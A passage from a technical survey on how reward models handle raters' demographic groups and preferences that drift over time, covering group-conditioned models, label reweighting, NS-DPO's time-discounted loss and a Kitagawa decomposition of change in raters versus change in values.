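The researchers used 111,780 labels from 5,002 raters, drawn from the toxicity dataset that jury learning also used. They modelled gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time, and tested on comments that the raters had not labelled in training. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments. For male raters, macro F1 was 68.00 without group layers, 67.66 with real groups and 67.63 with shuffled groups. No difference was statistically significant for any group, and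 in most groups the shuffled version had the highest average.

This test could have missed a small benefit, because scores varied between runs by about half a point for men, about a point for women, and six points or more for the 23 non-binary raters. The dataset also covers toxicity in general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the comments are about the groups being modelled. Still, pooling labels within a group is supposed to help most when each person has labelled few comments, and it didn't noticeably help here, even though raters had labelled only 22 each on average.

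### When attributes work as a name

Single attributes may be too coarse. Men of 20 may judge differently from men of 60, or men with a degree from men without one. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, therefore gave the model each rater's age, gender, race and education together. It used five datasets in which 2,614 raters had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment.

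The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each rater's label. They compared four inputs: the text alone, and the text preceded by the rater's attributes, the rater's code, or both. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points, enough to detect small differences.

For new texts from raters seen in training, adding attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the code improved them much more, and adding attributes to the code made little further difference. For raters not seen in training, attributes gave a negligible gain over the text alone. The codes were plain text in the input, a method that failed for Dong and colleagues on their six sharply opposed raters, so it doesn't always fail.

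If the model had learned how age or education affects judgements, its predictions should have improved for new raters as well as known ones. *Beyond Demographics* explains the gain for known raters by the fact that a combination of attributes can identify a person. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were White women aged 18–24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45–49 with no education beyond high school. His four attributes identify him as well as his name would, so the model can learn to associate them with his personal habits.

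To check this, the researchers compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters who shared a common combination. The gains were largest for the unique raters. For the others, attributes brought no consistent or substantial improvement, even though the model had more people per combination to learn from.

Alternatively, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, people with rare combinations may have had more distinctive experiences that really do shape their judgements. Even then, a developer would be little better off, because a model with data from only one person with a given combination can't separate the effect of the combination from that person's quirks.

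The number of raters also limits what these results can rule out. To learn how a group judges, a model needs labels from many members of the group, however many labels each one gives. For intimacy and offensiveness, the test on new raters left fewer than 200 people to train on, which is few for estimating small effects of four attributes and their combinations. But the sentiment data had 1,036 training raters, and attributes didn't help there either.

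Studies don't all agree on this. Orlikowski and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while rater codes made predictions worse than using the text alone. They leave open whether the difference comes from the datasets or the model designs.

### Adding groups to identity, or to nothing

In jury learning, group information alone reduced error from 0.90 to 0.81. Gordon and colleagues measured that improvement against a model with no rater information, whereas the 2023 experiment added groups to a model that already had a layer for each rater. The results are compatible because group information can help when the model has nothing else about the rater and still add nothing when it has the rater's identity. Gordon and colleagues didn't test a model with identity but not groups, so their results don't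 show whether groups contributed anything to the full model, which used both.

The shrinkage formula for raters with few labels shows why a group's value fades. With τ² again the variance between raters and σ² the noise in one label, the remaining uncertainty about a rater after n labels, expressed as a variance, is

1 / (1/v + n/σ²),

where v is the uncertainty before any labels. Without group information, v = τ². If groups explain 10% of the variance between raters, knowing the group lowers v to 0.9τ². If τ²/σ² is again 0.05, the group removes this much of the original uncertainty:

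| Labels from the rater | Uncertainty left, group unknown | Uncertainty left, group known | Removed by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 16.4% | 0.3% |

Once the model has 20 labels from a rater, knowing the rater's demographic group helps the model about a quarter as much as it did at the start. The labels already reflect any influence of age or education on the rater's judgement, along with everything else that shapes it.

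Some of jury learning's gain from group attributes may also have come from those attributes identifying individual raters. Its group-only version received seven attributes, and all the raters in its test had appeared in training. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2,500 combinations of six attributes among 17,172 raters in the same dataset. That averages about seven raters per combination, so the rarer combinations probably matched one or two people.

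### A model built around groups

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier designs made poor use of groups because every rater passed through the same network. Their model, DEM-MoE (demographic-aware mixture of experts), has several small networks called experts, as many as there are demographic groups. Its input x joins a vector for the text, a vector for the rater and vectors for the rater's groups. A gate then computes a weight p_j for each expert j, keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights, and combines their outputs:

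h = Σ_j p_j · f_j(x).

A final layer turns h into a predicted rating. Extra terms in the loss influence which experts the model uses, and nobody assigns an expert to women or to people over 60. These terms penalise the model for relying on a few experts, for having experts that produce similar outputs, and for sending different groups to the same experts. In principle, people who judge alike then share an expert even if they belong to different groups.

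Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models:

- a matrix factorisation, which knows only which rater and which text are involved
- ModernBERT, which sees only the text
- the fine-tuned Llama model from *Beyond Demographics*
- a model with learned vectors for raters but no groups
- jury learning

They used five datasets. For the one new dataset, 589 people read excerpts from prostate cancer consultations, imagined being the patient, and rated how the doctor communicated.

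Xu and colleagues broke down each model's error by gender, race, age and other rater attributes. DEM-MoE had the lowest error on toxicity in every breakdown. It was also best on offensiveness in every breakdown except race, and on the medical consultations in every breakdown except gender, where it tied for best. On politeness it tied for best only in the gender and education breakdowns. It did worse on safety, where the Llama model outperformed it. The researchers attribute this to the weak link between demographics and safety ratings. On the safety data, two of the model's experts handled nearly all the raters.

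So the design does well where groups differ and raters disagree, but it is less clear that knowing the groups is the reason. Jury learning receives the same three kinds of input, so DEM-MoE's lead over it must come from the architecture or the training, and DEM-MoE has about five times as many trainable parameters (2.47 million against 0.49 million). Xu and colleagues reply that some larger models did worse, which is a fair but limited point. None of the five models they compare with DEM-MoE is a version of it with the groups shuffled, which was the decisive control in the 2023 experiment.

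Most test raters also appeared in the training data, from 85% on safety to 92% on offensiveness, but on toxicity the overlap was only 40%. DEM-MoE's clear win on toxicity is therefore the best hint that demographic groups can help with new raters when a dataset has thousands of raters. In a separate comparison of known and new raters, however, DEM-MoE was only about as good as its competitors on toxicity. That comparison averaged the ratings of each comment, which may have hidden differences between individuals.

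Groups with few raters remain a problem for any such model. Xu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by having language models rate texts as a person with given attributes would. The extra labels helped on offensiveness and safety but not on the medical consultations, where people's ratings depended on their own experience of healthcare. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas chosen to cover a range of views, which makes it doubtful that the gain came from better coverage of groups.

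### Predicting a person and correcting an average

All these experiments test whether a rater's group predicts that individual's labels. A developer whose mix of raters has changed may only need to estimate what the average label would have been with the old mix, which is easier. Group membership can be nearly useless for predicting individual labels and still matter a good deal for the average.

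Suppose retired nurses pick the cautious headache answer 55% of the time and other raters pick it 45% of the time. An even mix of the two groups picks it 50% of the time. If each label is coded as 1 for the cautious answer and 0 for the direct one, the variance of the labels is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership explains 0.0025/0.25, or 1%, of the variance. Someone who knows whether a rater is a retired nurse can guess the label correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

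A change in the mix of raters can reverse the majority preference even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nurses supply 80% of the labels in January but only 20% in December. The share for the cautious answer falls from 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% to 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 45% = 47%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each month would score the cautious answer 0.12 points higher than the other answer in January and 0.12 points lower in December. With 10,000 labels a month on such choices, sampling error would be about half a percentage point, so the six-point shift would be easy to detect.

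The gap between the groups, d, is 0.10 here, and only one of the two calculations squares it. If a fraction π of the labels comes from nurses, the variance between the groups is π(1 − π)d², which is small because d² is only 0.01. The shift in the average is the change in π times d, or 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Survey researchers correct such shifts by weighting each response by P/S, where P is the group's share of the target population and S is its share of the sample. To restore the January mix in December, the developer would give each nurse's label a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and every other label a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted share is then 53% again. A group-conditioned model can do something similar by predicting each group's preference and averaging the predictions, using the January shares as weights.

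Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting on classifiers for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated a population in which half the people were more inclined than the other half to flag a tweet. A representative training set had six labels from each half for every tweet. They made a skewed set by deleting half of the stricter raters' labels, then corrected it by using each remaining strict label twice, which is the same as giving it a weight of 2.

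For offensive language, the skewed mix of raters hardly affected the F1 score but worsened calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probability matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive. The calibration error grew as the two types of rater differed more, and the correction brought it close to that of the representative set. A reward model also has to learn such shares, so a developer who checks only whether it picks the response most raters prefer could miss the effect of a changed mix.

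For hate speech, however, the representative set itself had the worst calibration over part of the range, and the correction brought no clear improvement. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data. When they kept only the tweets on which raters were most evenly split, the corrected sets did better than the skewed ones on both tasks.

The researchers built the two types of rater themselves, so the simulation shows that weighting works when the groups are known and the members of each group lean the same way. Real demographic groups are less uniform. Weighting by age won't undo a change in the number of nurses unless age happens to be correlated with that change, and copying the labels of a few raters also gives their quirks more weight. For weighting to work, the developer has to record an attribute that is related to the preference, know its share in the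 target population, and have enough people from each group in the later batches. Even then, weighting by group assumes that the nurses who label in December judge as the January nurses did.

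## How can a reward model use the date of a label?

If the nurses' own judgement changes during the year, the date on each label might help. The developer can make the date an input, so that the model learns r(x, y, t) and can score the same headache answer differently for January and for December. The developer can also use the date to weight the labels, so that older ones count for less in training. The simplest option is to train only on labels from after a cut-off date.

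A reward model that takes the date as an input learns from every label and can still predict what raters would have picked in January. Giving old labels less weight, or dropping those from before a cut-off date, produces an ordinary reward r(x, y) meant for the present but loses some of the information in the old labels.

### The date as text

Language models have already used date inputs to learn facts that change. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. A language model trained on news from both years without dates can only split its confidence between the two clubs, much as a pooled reward model averages January and December labels. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a short prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text, without changing the architecture of the language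 model, T5.

They trained on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested how well the model filled in missing names. For comparison, they trained one model on the same texts without dates, and nine more models on one year each. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Training | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
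|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| One model with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The prefix raised the score by 1.5 to 2.4 points over the model without dates, and it helped even for 2019 and 2020, which were not in the training data. The yearly models did best on news from their own years, but together they had nine times as many parameters. The 2018 model had to be used for 2019 and 2020, and it did worse on news from those years than the model without dates.

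*Keeping in Time* (2023) uses the same kind of prefix with a model that labels texts as positive or negative. The sentence "I really do enjoy being single" scored 0.503 with the prefix for 2013, 0.510 with 2018 and 0.495 with 2023. Scores above 0.5 count as positive, so the label was positive for 2013 and 2018 and negative for 2023. But the scores differ by at most 0.015, which is too little to infer much about attitudes to being single.

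The date of a label affects a reward model's predicted choice only if the model learns that the date changes the gap between the two answers' rewards, for example because raters have come to prefer direct answers to medical questions. Both answers in a comparison have the same date, so in a reward of the form r(x, y) + c(t), the term c(t) cancels out, just as a rater's offset does in PEBS.

### A Bradley–Terry model with a date

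Son and colleagues start from the Dynamic Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians had already used for sports tournaments, where a team's strength can change between matches. It adds the date t to the reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at date t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t)).

Suppose again that 80% of raters pick the cautious headache answer in January and 40% in December. This model can fit both months exactly by scoring the cautious answer log(80/20), or 1.39 points, above the direct answer in January and 0.41 points below it in December.

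However, the formula alone doesn't say how January's reward is related to February's. Without a further assumption, fitting it amounts to training a separate reward model for each date, and each of these models would have few labels. Son and colleagues avoid this by estimating the reward only for the present date T. They divide the past into time steps 1 to T − 1 and minimise

−Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺, T) − r(x_i, y_i⁻, T)),

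where t_i is the time step of label i and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels are from step T − 1, so their weight is γ⁰ = 1. Each step further back multiplies the weight by γ.

This loss always uses the reward at T, so it treats a January label as evidence of today's preference, but gives it less weight. The trained model therefore has no date input and can't predict what raters preferred in January, although the formula behind it has a separate reward for every date. If γ is 1, all labels have the same weight and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

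### From DPO to NS-DPO

Son and colleagues apply these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Li and colleagues used to train chatbots directly on comparisons. DPO makes the response the rater picked more likely relative to the other one, and measures the change in each response's probability from its value before training.

The DPO loss follows from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a chatbot that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original. Let q₀(y | x) be the probability that the original chatbot gives response y to prompt x, q(y | x) the probability after training, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best chatbot for this goal has q(y | x) proportional to q₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

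r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / q₀(y | x)) + c(x).

So the chatbot's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The DPO loss for one label is therefore

−log σ(β log(q(y⁺ | x) / q₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(q(y⁻ | x) / q₀(y⁻ | x))).

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) repeats this derivation with r(x, y, T) as the reward. The implied reward has the same form, so substituting it into the weighted loss gives the usual DPO loss with each label's term multiplied by γ^(T − t − 1). A developer who trains a separate reward model can use the same weights in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

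### How much data the weights leave

Suppose a developer has the same number of labels from each of 100 time steps and sets γ to 0.95. A label's weight then halves about every 13.5 steps, and a label 50 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08.

The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label. Here it gives about 38.5 steps' worth of labels out of 100. If the developer collected 10,000 labels, they now give about as much precision as 3,850 equally weighted ones, so the standard error of an estimated preference is about 1.6 times larger. If nobody's preferences changed, the weighting reduces precision without any benefit.

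Collecting labels for longer doesn't recover the sample size lost by giving older labels less weight. As the history grows, the effective sample size approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps of labels, which is 39 for γ = 0.95. Near that limit, each new step of labels only replaces the weight that the older ones lose.

The effect of γ also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose half of the headache labels are from January and half are from December. If a step is a month, the January labels are 11 steps older and have a weight of 0.57. The weighted share for the cautious answer is 54.5%, so the model still scores it higher than the direct one, although December's raters prefer the direct one. If a step is a week, the January labels are about 48 steps older and have a weight of 0.09. The weighted share is then 43%, and the cautious answer scores 0.28 points lower than the direct one, compared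 with 0.41 points lower using December's labels alone.

A sliding window gives full weight to labels from the last w steps and none to earlier ones. With a long history, a window of 39 steps has the same effective sample size as exponential weighting with γ = 0.95, and the average label is 19 steps old under both.

Fading weights and the window respond differently to a sudden change, though. Ten steps after everyone's preference flips, the new labels have 40% of the total weight under γ = 0.95 but make up 26% of the window. They reach a majority after 14 steps with fading weights and after 20 with the window. After 39 steps, the window contains no old labels, while old labels still have about 14% of the total weight under fading weights.

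### How fast old labels should fade

Choosing γ means balancing two kinds of error, which Son and colleagues call learning error and tracking error. If γ is low, only a few labels have much weight, so the estimate is noisy (learning error). If γ is close to 1, the estimate is less noisy, but labels that reflect an outdated preference pull it away from the current preference (tracking error).

The tracking error depends on how far preferences have moved. Son and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response. Let θ_t be the list of the d true weights at step t. They assume that

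Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the change from one step to the next. B_T is the variation budget, an upper limit on the total distance that the true weights travel. One large jump uses as much of the budget as a slow movement over the same distance in a straight line. A change that later reverses uses it twice, even though preferences end up where they started.

They then recommend

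γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2).

More drift lowers γ, so old labels lose weight faster. If B_T is close to zero, γ is close to 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Because of the square root, overestimating B_T by a factor of four only doubles 1 − γ.

With this γ, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, meaning the gap in average present-day reward between the best possible chatbot and the trained one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

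d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

where n is the number of labels. Without drift, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2). To halve the limit, a developer needs four times as many labels if preferences are stable and 16 times as many if they drift. To cut it to a tenth, the developer needs 100 times as many labels or 10,000 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, so an actual chatbot may do much better.

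Even this slow rate assumes that B_T stays fixed as n grows. In the theorem, each step has a similar number of labels, so more labels means more steps. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the upper bound on the regret grows like n^(1/4). The theorem then doesn't guarantee that collecting labels for longer will help. This fits the effective sample size, which stops growing if γ stays the same.

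The theorem also assumes that the developer knows B_T, the total distance the true weights move. The developer doesn't need to know when or how preferences changed, but the total distance is hard to determine because nobody observes the true weights. In a large language model, even d has no obvious value, since the features change during training. It would be more practical to try several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts recent labels left out of training, although those are the labels the developer most wants to train on.

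### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a small artificial problem with eight weights and 100 steps, each with 20 labels. The true weights turned gradually during the middle third of the steps and stayed fixed before and after. They moved a total distance of about 3.14, for which the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the new preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. Above 0.97, its results approached those of ordinary DPO, which did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the final stable period, reached similar accuracy but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included outdated labels.

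The choice of γ makes little difference here, probably because the problem is unusually easy. At γ = 0.5 the effective sample size is three steps, or 60 labels. That can be enough to estimate eight weights, but it would be far too few for a reward model that has to handle any prompt.

#### Opinions that move from one country to another

The larger tests used Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one, Son and colleagues used survey questions about global issues, along with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. They based the preference labels on American opinions for the first third of 100 steps and on German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions for the last third. In the middle third, they gradually shifted the mix from American opinions to those of the other country. This shift could represent either a change of raters or a change in the same raters'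 opinions.

They then tested the models on questions absent from training, using the other country's opinions. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO ranked the preferred answer higher in more than 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore the date and 50% for guessing. The researchers kept only answers whose support differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, so the drift was stronger than on a typical survey question.

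#### Switches between two reward models

In another test, Son and colleagues used existing reward models in place of human raters. PairRM labelled the pairs before a certain step, and ArmoRM labelled them from that step on. ArmoRM also supplied the test labels and the desired preferences. The table shows how much of the training data was up to date, with and without the weights for γ = 0.95.

| ArmoRM's labels begin at step | Share of all labels | Share of total weight |
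|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The researchers also varied how often the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100% of pairs. When they disagreed on every pair and the switch came at step 81, four out of five training labels were the opposite of the right answer. Ordinary DPO then learned the old preference, while NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy. When the switch came late and the reward models disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO.

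NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when there was no drift and when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. Son and colleagues conclude that a developer who isn't sure whether preferences have drifted loses nothing by using NS-DPO. But they had 10,000 training labels for this task, and the equivalent of 3,850 may have been enough. A developer with only a few hundred labels about medication would be more likely to notice the loss.

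#### From helpfulness to safety

The last test used labels based on two ArmoRM scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The two scores often conflict on the prompts used, such as requests for dangerous information. In the gradual version, the labels followed helpfulness for the first third of the period, shifted smoothly toward safety in the middle third, and followed safety after that. NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than DPO on the final preference.

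In the sudden version, the labels switched from helpfulness to safety at one step, and NS-DPO's lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. Here Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step at which the switch happened:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − switch step).

For a switch at step 80, γ is about 0.77, and labels from before the switch have weights below 0.01. Setting γ from the date of the switch gives NS-DPO information that ordinary DPO didn't have, and that a developer wouldn't have either. The natural comparison is a simple cut-off, because a developer who knew the date could train only on the 20 or so steps since the switch. With γ = 0.77, the effective sample size is fewer than eight steps. But Son and colleagues used such a cut-off, the sliding window, only on the small artificial problem, so their Llama results don't show whether fading weights are better than discarding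 old labels.

### The time step in the prompt

Son and colleagues also tried the date as an input. Their method, tDPO, adds the time step to each prompt and otherwise trains like ordinary DPO. On the country data, it did not do meaningfully better than DPO without dates. Son and colleagues don't investigate why.

The test pairs came from step 101, which was not in the training data, so the model had to infer that step 101 resembles step 100. The model of Dhingra and colleagues did handle unseen years, but years have a meaning that it could learn from ordinary text, and time steps in an experiment do not. Dhingra and colleagues also had about a million articles for each year, whereas tDPO had about 100 comparisons for each step.

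The wording of the date may matter too. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) tested how well small language models recall when events happened. The best wording put the day first, as in an ordinary English sentence, but reached only 12.3% accuracy. Starting with the year lowered accuracy further.

To help, the time step must also change the difference in reward between two responses. Nothing in tDPO makes the model use it this way, and learning the average preference without the time step may be easier. A reward of the form r₀(x, y) + t · r₁(x, y) would build in this dependence on time, because r₁ would capture which responses raters come to like more as time passes. However, it assumes a steady trend, so it would describe a sudden switch poorly.

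Giving the trained model the same pair with different time steps would help narrow down the cause. If the predicted preference stays American or stays at the average of the two countries, the model isn't using the step. If it moves toward the German preference up to step 100 and then fails at 101, the problem is extrapolation. Until someone runs this test, tDPO's result is weak evidence against date inputs in general. Rater codes in the prompt also failed in one study but worked in another.

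### Labels with real dates

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in these tests, choosing what would change, how much and when. Real preferences may change less, change only on some topics, or change and then change back. There seems to be no published test of NS-DPO on preference labels with their real collection dates. Suitable data are also scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, notes that existing benchmarks mostly record each user's preferences at a single time.

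Some studies with real dates suggest that there may be little for the date to correct. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained language models to predict preferences between scientific papers and tested them on 904 pairs from 2025 as well as on earlier ones. Accuracy was 80.4% on the 2025 pairs and 80.9% on the earlier ones for a smaller model, and 81.4% and 83.4% for a larger one. Neither model used the date. (Both were built on language models released in the summer of 2025, which might have seen some of the newer papers.)

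Chen and colleagues found a similar result for choices between two answers on Chatbot Arena in 2024, where the trend was flat. Within the margin of error, the stronger model's share of these choices changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over more than seven months. In the second half of 2023 the share had fallen up to 9.4 points below its May level, but few people voted then and the models were a small, early set. If the 2024 result holds for preferences more generally, giving older labels less weight would have thrown away data from that year without making the reward model more up to date.

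A date correction removed most of the upward trend in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena. For each of the models with the most votes, Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only comparisons that didn't involve that model. They then subtracted that amount from the share of "both are bad" votes in the model's own comparisons. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction works because voters became harsher toward nearly all the models. This shared change is a real-world case of the term c(t), so correcting for it would help a reward model that predicts absolute ratings, but the correction would cancel out in a choice between two answers.

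The kidney study also suggests that fresh labels can matter. Keswani and colleagues trained a small Bradley–Terry model on each participant's choices from one session and tested it on the later sessions. For the 153 participants with the least stable choices, the error grew with the number of questions since training in three out of four cases. Indecision alone would make these people equally hard to predict at every distance from training, so part of the growth probably reflects real change in their preferences. The trend was weaker for the other participants.

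Keswani and colleagues did not try fading weights on these data. They think such weights suit people who have changed their minds, and that noisy answers need a different remedy. If a participant is merely tired in the last session, fading weights give that session's answers the most influence.

A recent label can also be poorly informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually rate a chatbot's answer immediately, before they can know the consequences of acting on it. Someone who takes the two painkillers on Monday and rates the advice on Thursday knows more about its quality than someone who reads and rates it on Friday, but fading weights would count the Friday label more heavily.

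## Which designs separate a change of raters from a change of values?

Son and colleagues simulated a drift from one country's preferences to another's. That drift could represent either new raters or the same raters changing their minds, and weighting labels by date treats both cases alike. To tell them apart, a developer also needs to know something about who gave the labels at each date.

Suppose two groups of raters, A and B, label the headache pair in two rounds a year apart. The table gives each group's share of the labels and how often its raters pick the cautious answer.

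| Group | Share of labels, round 1 | Picks caution, round 1 | Share of labels, round 2 | Picks caution, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 68% | 100% | 52% |

The overall share of labels favoring the cautious answer falls by 16 points. Some of this is population change, because group A favors that answer more often and now supplies a smaller share of the labels. The rest is value change, assuming for now that the fall within group A from 80% to 70% means its members changed their minds.

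### Dividing the fall between the two causes

Demographers have long had the same problem. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that divides such a difference into the parts due to each cause. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that her formula is a special case of a regression method economists use to study wage gaps.

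Let π_t(g) be group g's share of the labels in round t, and p_t(g) the rate at which its raters pick the cautious answer. Then

P₂ − P₁ = Σ_g (π₂(g) − π₁(g)) · (p₁(g) + p₂(g))/2 + Σ_g (p₂(g) − p₁(g)) · (π₁(g) + π₂(g))/2.

The first sum is the effect of the mix. Group A's share of the labels falls by 30 points, and its average rate over the two rounds is 75%, which gives −22.5 points. Group B's share rises by 30 points at a rate of 40%, which gives +12, so the mix accounts for a fall of 10.5 points. The second sum is the effect of changed judgements. A's rate falls by 10 points, and A supplies 55% of the labels on average, which lowers the overall rate by 5.5 points. B's rate didn't change, so it adds nothing to this sum.

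The formula averages the two rounds, and using either round alone as the base gives a different split. With the first round's mix of raters, A's 10-point change is weighted by A's 70% share of the labels, so changed judgements account for 7 points and the changed mix for the other 9. With the second round's mix, A's share is 40%, so judgements account for 4 points and the mix for 12.

The answers differ because the two changes overlap. The share would have fallen by 12 points if only the mix had changed, and by 7 if only the judgements had changed. These add up to 19, 3 more than the actual fall, because A's change of mind matters less once A supplies fewer labels. A three-part version of the formula reports these 3 points as a separate interaction, while the averaged version gives half of them to each cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an economics paper,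 uses the three-part version for its main results and the averaged one as an alternative.

A developer can choose the base by deciding whose preferences the reward model should represent. If the first round's mix of raters was the intended one, the useful figure is that mix's rate today, which is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%. The intended raters' preferences have then shifted by 7 points, and the other 9 points come from the change in who was hired. If the chatbot's users are half A and half B, the relevant value change is 5 points, which differs from the result under either round's mix.

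The calculation needs only the shares and rates for each group. A contractor that won't release records about individual raters could still supply those.

### What each reward model predicts

The next table shows the share that each of four reward models would predict for each round if the rounds were the same size and each model fit its data as well as it could.

| Inputs besides the prompt and responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Predicted fall |
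|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Date | 68% | 52% | 16 |
| Group | 65.5% | 54.5% | 10.9 |
| Group and date | 68% | 52% | 16 |

With the date as its only extra input, the model fits both rounds exactly, but it can represent the 16-point fall only as a change over time. A developer who took the whole fall for a change in values would be wrong about most of it.

With the group as its only extra input, the model has one rate per group for both rounds. B's rate is 40%. A's is 76.4%, which is closer to 80% than to 70% because A gave more labels in round 1. The model can predict a fall only from the change in the mix of groups, which gives 0.3 × (76.4% − 40%) = 10.9 points. The other 5.1 points of the fall remain as error. A developer who compared the model's predictions with the labels round by round would see this error, and would at least know that something other than the mix of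 recorded groups had changed.

A model that takes both inputs can learn all four rates. The developer can use it to predict each group's rate at each date, then put those predictions into Kitagawa's formula to recover 10.5 and 5.5.

This works only if the model lets each group change by a different amount. A simpler model that just adds a group term to a date term would have to shift A and B by the same amount in log-odds. Its best fit has A falling from 78.2% to 73.2% and B from 44.3% to 37.8%. The overall split would still look right, at about 10.4 and 5.6 points, but the model would attribute about half of the value change to group B, where nobody changed their mind. A developer would therefore predict B's current preferences less accurately with this model than with the old labels.

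The rates are also estimated from samples. If each round has 1,000 independent labels on this pair, the estimated value change of 5.5 points has a standard error of about 2.2 points. This suggests a real change, but it could plausibly be 2 points or 9. Few developers collect 1,000 labels on one pair, so most would have to pool similar pairs and assume that preferences changed in the same way on all of them.

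### When the recorded groups are too coarse

A's rate could have fallen from 80% to 70% without anybody changing their mind. Suppose group A contains two subgroups that the dataset doesn't record. The first picks the cautious answer 90% of the time and the second 50%. In round 1 the first subgroup supplies 75% of A's labels, so A's rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. In round 2 it supplies only half of them, so A's rate is 70%.

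The labels are the same as in the original example, but now all 16 points come from population change. A model conditioned on group and date would still estimate 5.5 points of value change, and its fit to the data would not reveal the mistake.

Unrecorded subgroups can also hide a real change. Suppose everyone in the first subgroup became less cautious, so that the subgroup's rate fell from 90% to 80%, while the contractor stopped hiring from the second subgroup. A's rate would then be 80% in both rounds.

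Recording more attributes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Age and education may miss the attribute that matters, such as whether a rater has worked in a hospital. Each extra attribute also divides the labels into smaller groups, which makes the rates in each group noisier. With enough attributes, every rater is in a group of one, and the model then takes the rater's identity and the date as inputs.

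### Identity and date when nobody returns

For the headache pair, let the gap between the two rewards be

m + a_u + b_t,

where m is a constant, a_u belongs to rater u and b_t belongs to round t. Set b₁ to zero, so that b₂ is the change over time that all raters share. If b₂ is large, the model attributes the shift to changed values. If the new raters' a_u are lower than the old ones', it attributes the shift to the change of raters.

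If the contractor replaced its whole staff between the rounds, adding any number c to b₂ and subtracting c from every round-2 rater's a_u would leave all the predictions unchanged. The two changes cancel in each round-2 prediction, and the round-1 predictions contain neither term. The labels therefore can't determine c. In a full reward model, c could even differ for each prompt and pair of responses.

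The two versions differ only in their predictions for combinations of rater and date that nobody observed, such as January's raters labeling in December. A developer needs those predictions to separate the two causes, but accuracy on held-out labels can't test them.

Training still produces some value for b₂, and regularisation chooses it. Regularisation is a penalty on large parameters, and like shrinkage it keeps the model from trusting small amounts of data too much. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squares of b₂ and all the a_u, there are 100 new raters, and their gaps are on average one point lower than those of the old raters. If the date term carries a fraction s of that point, the shift adds

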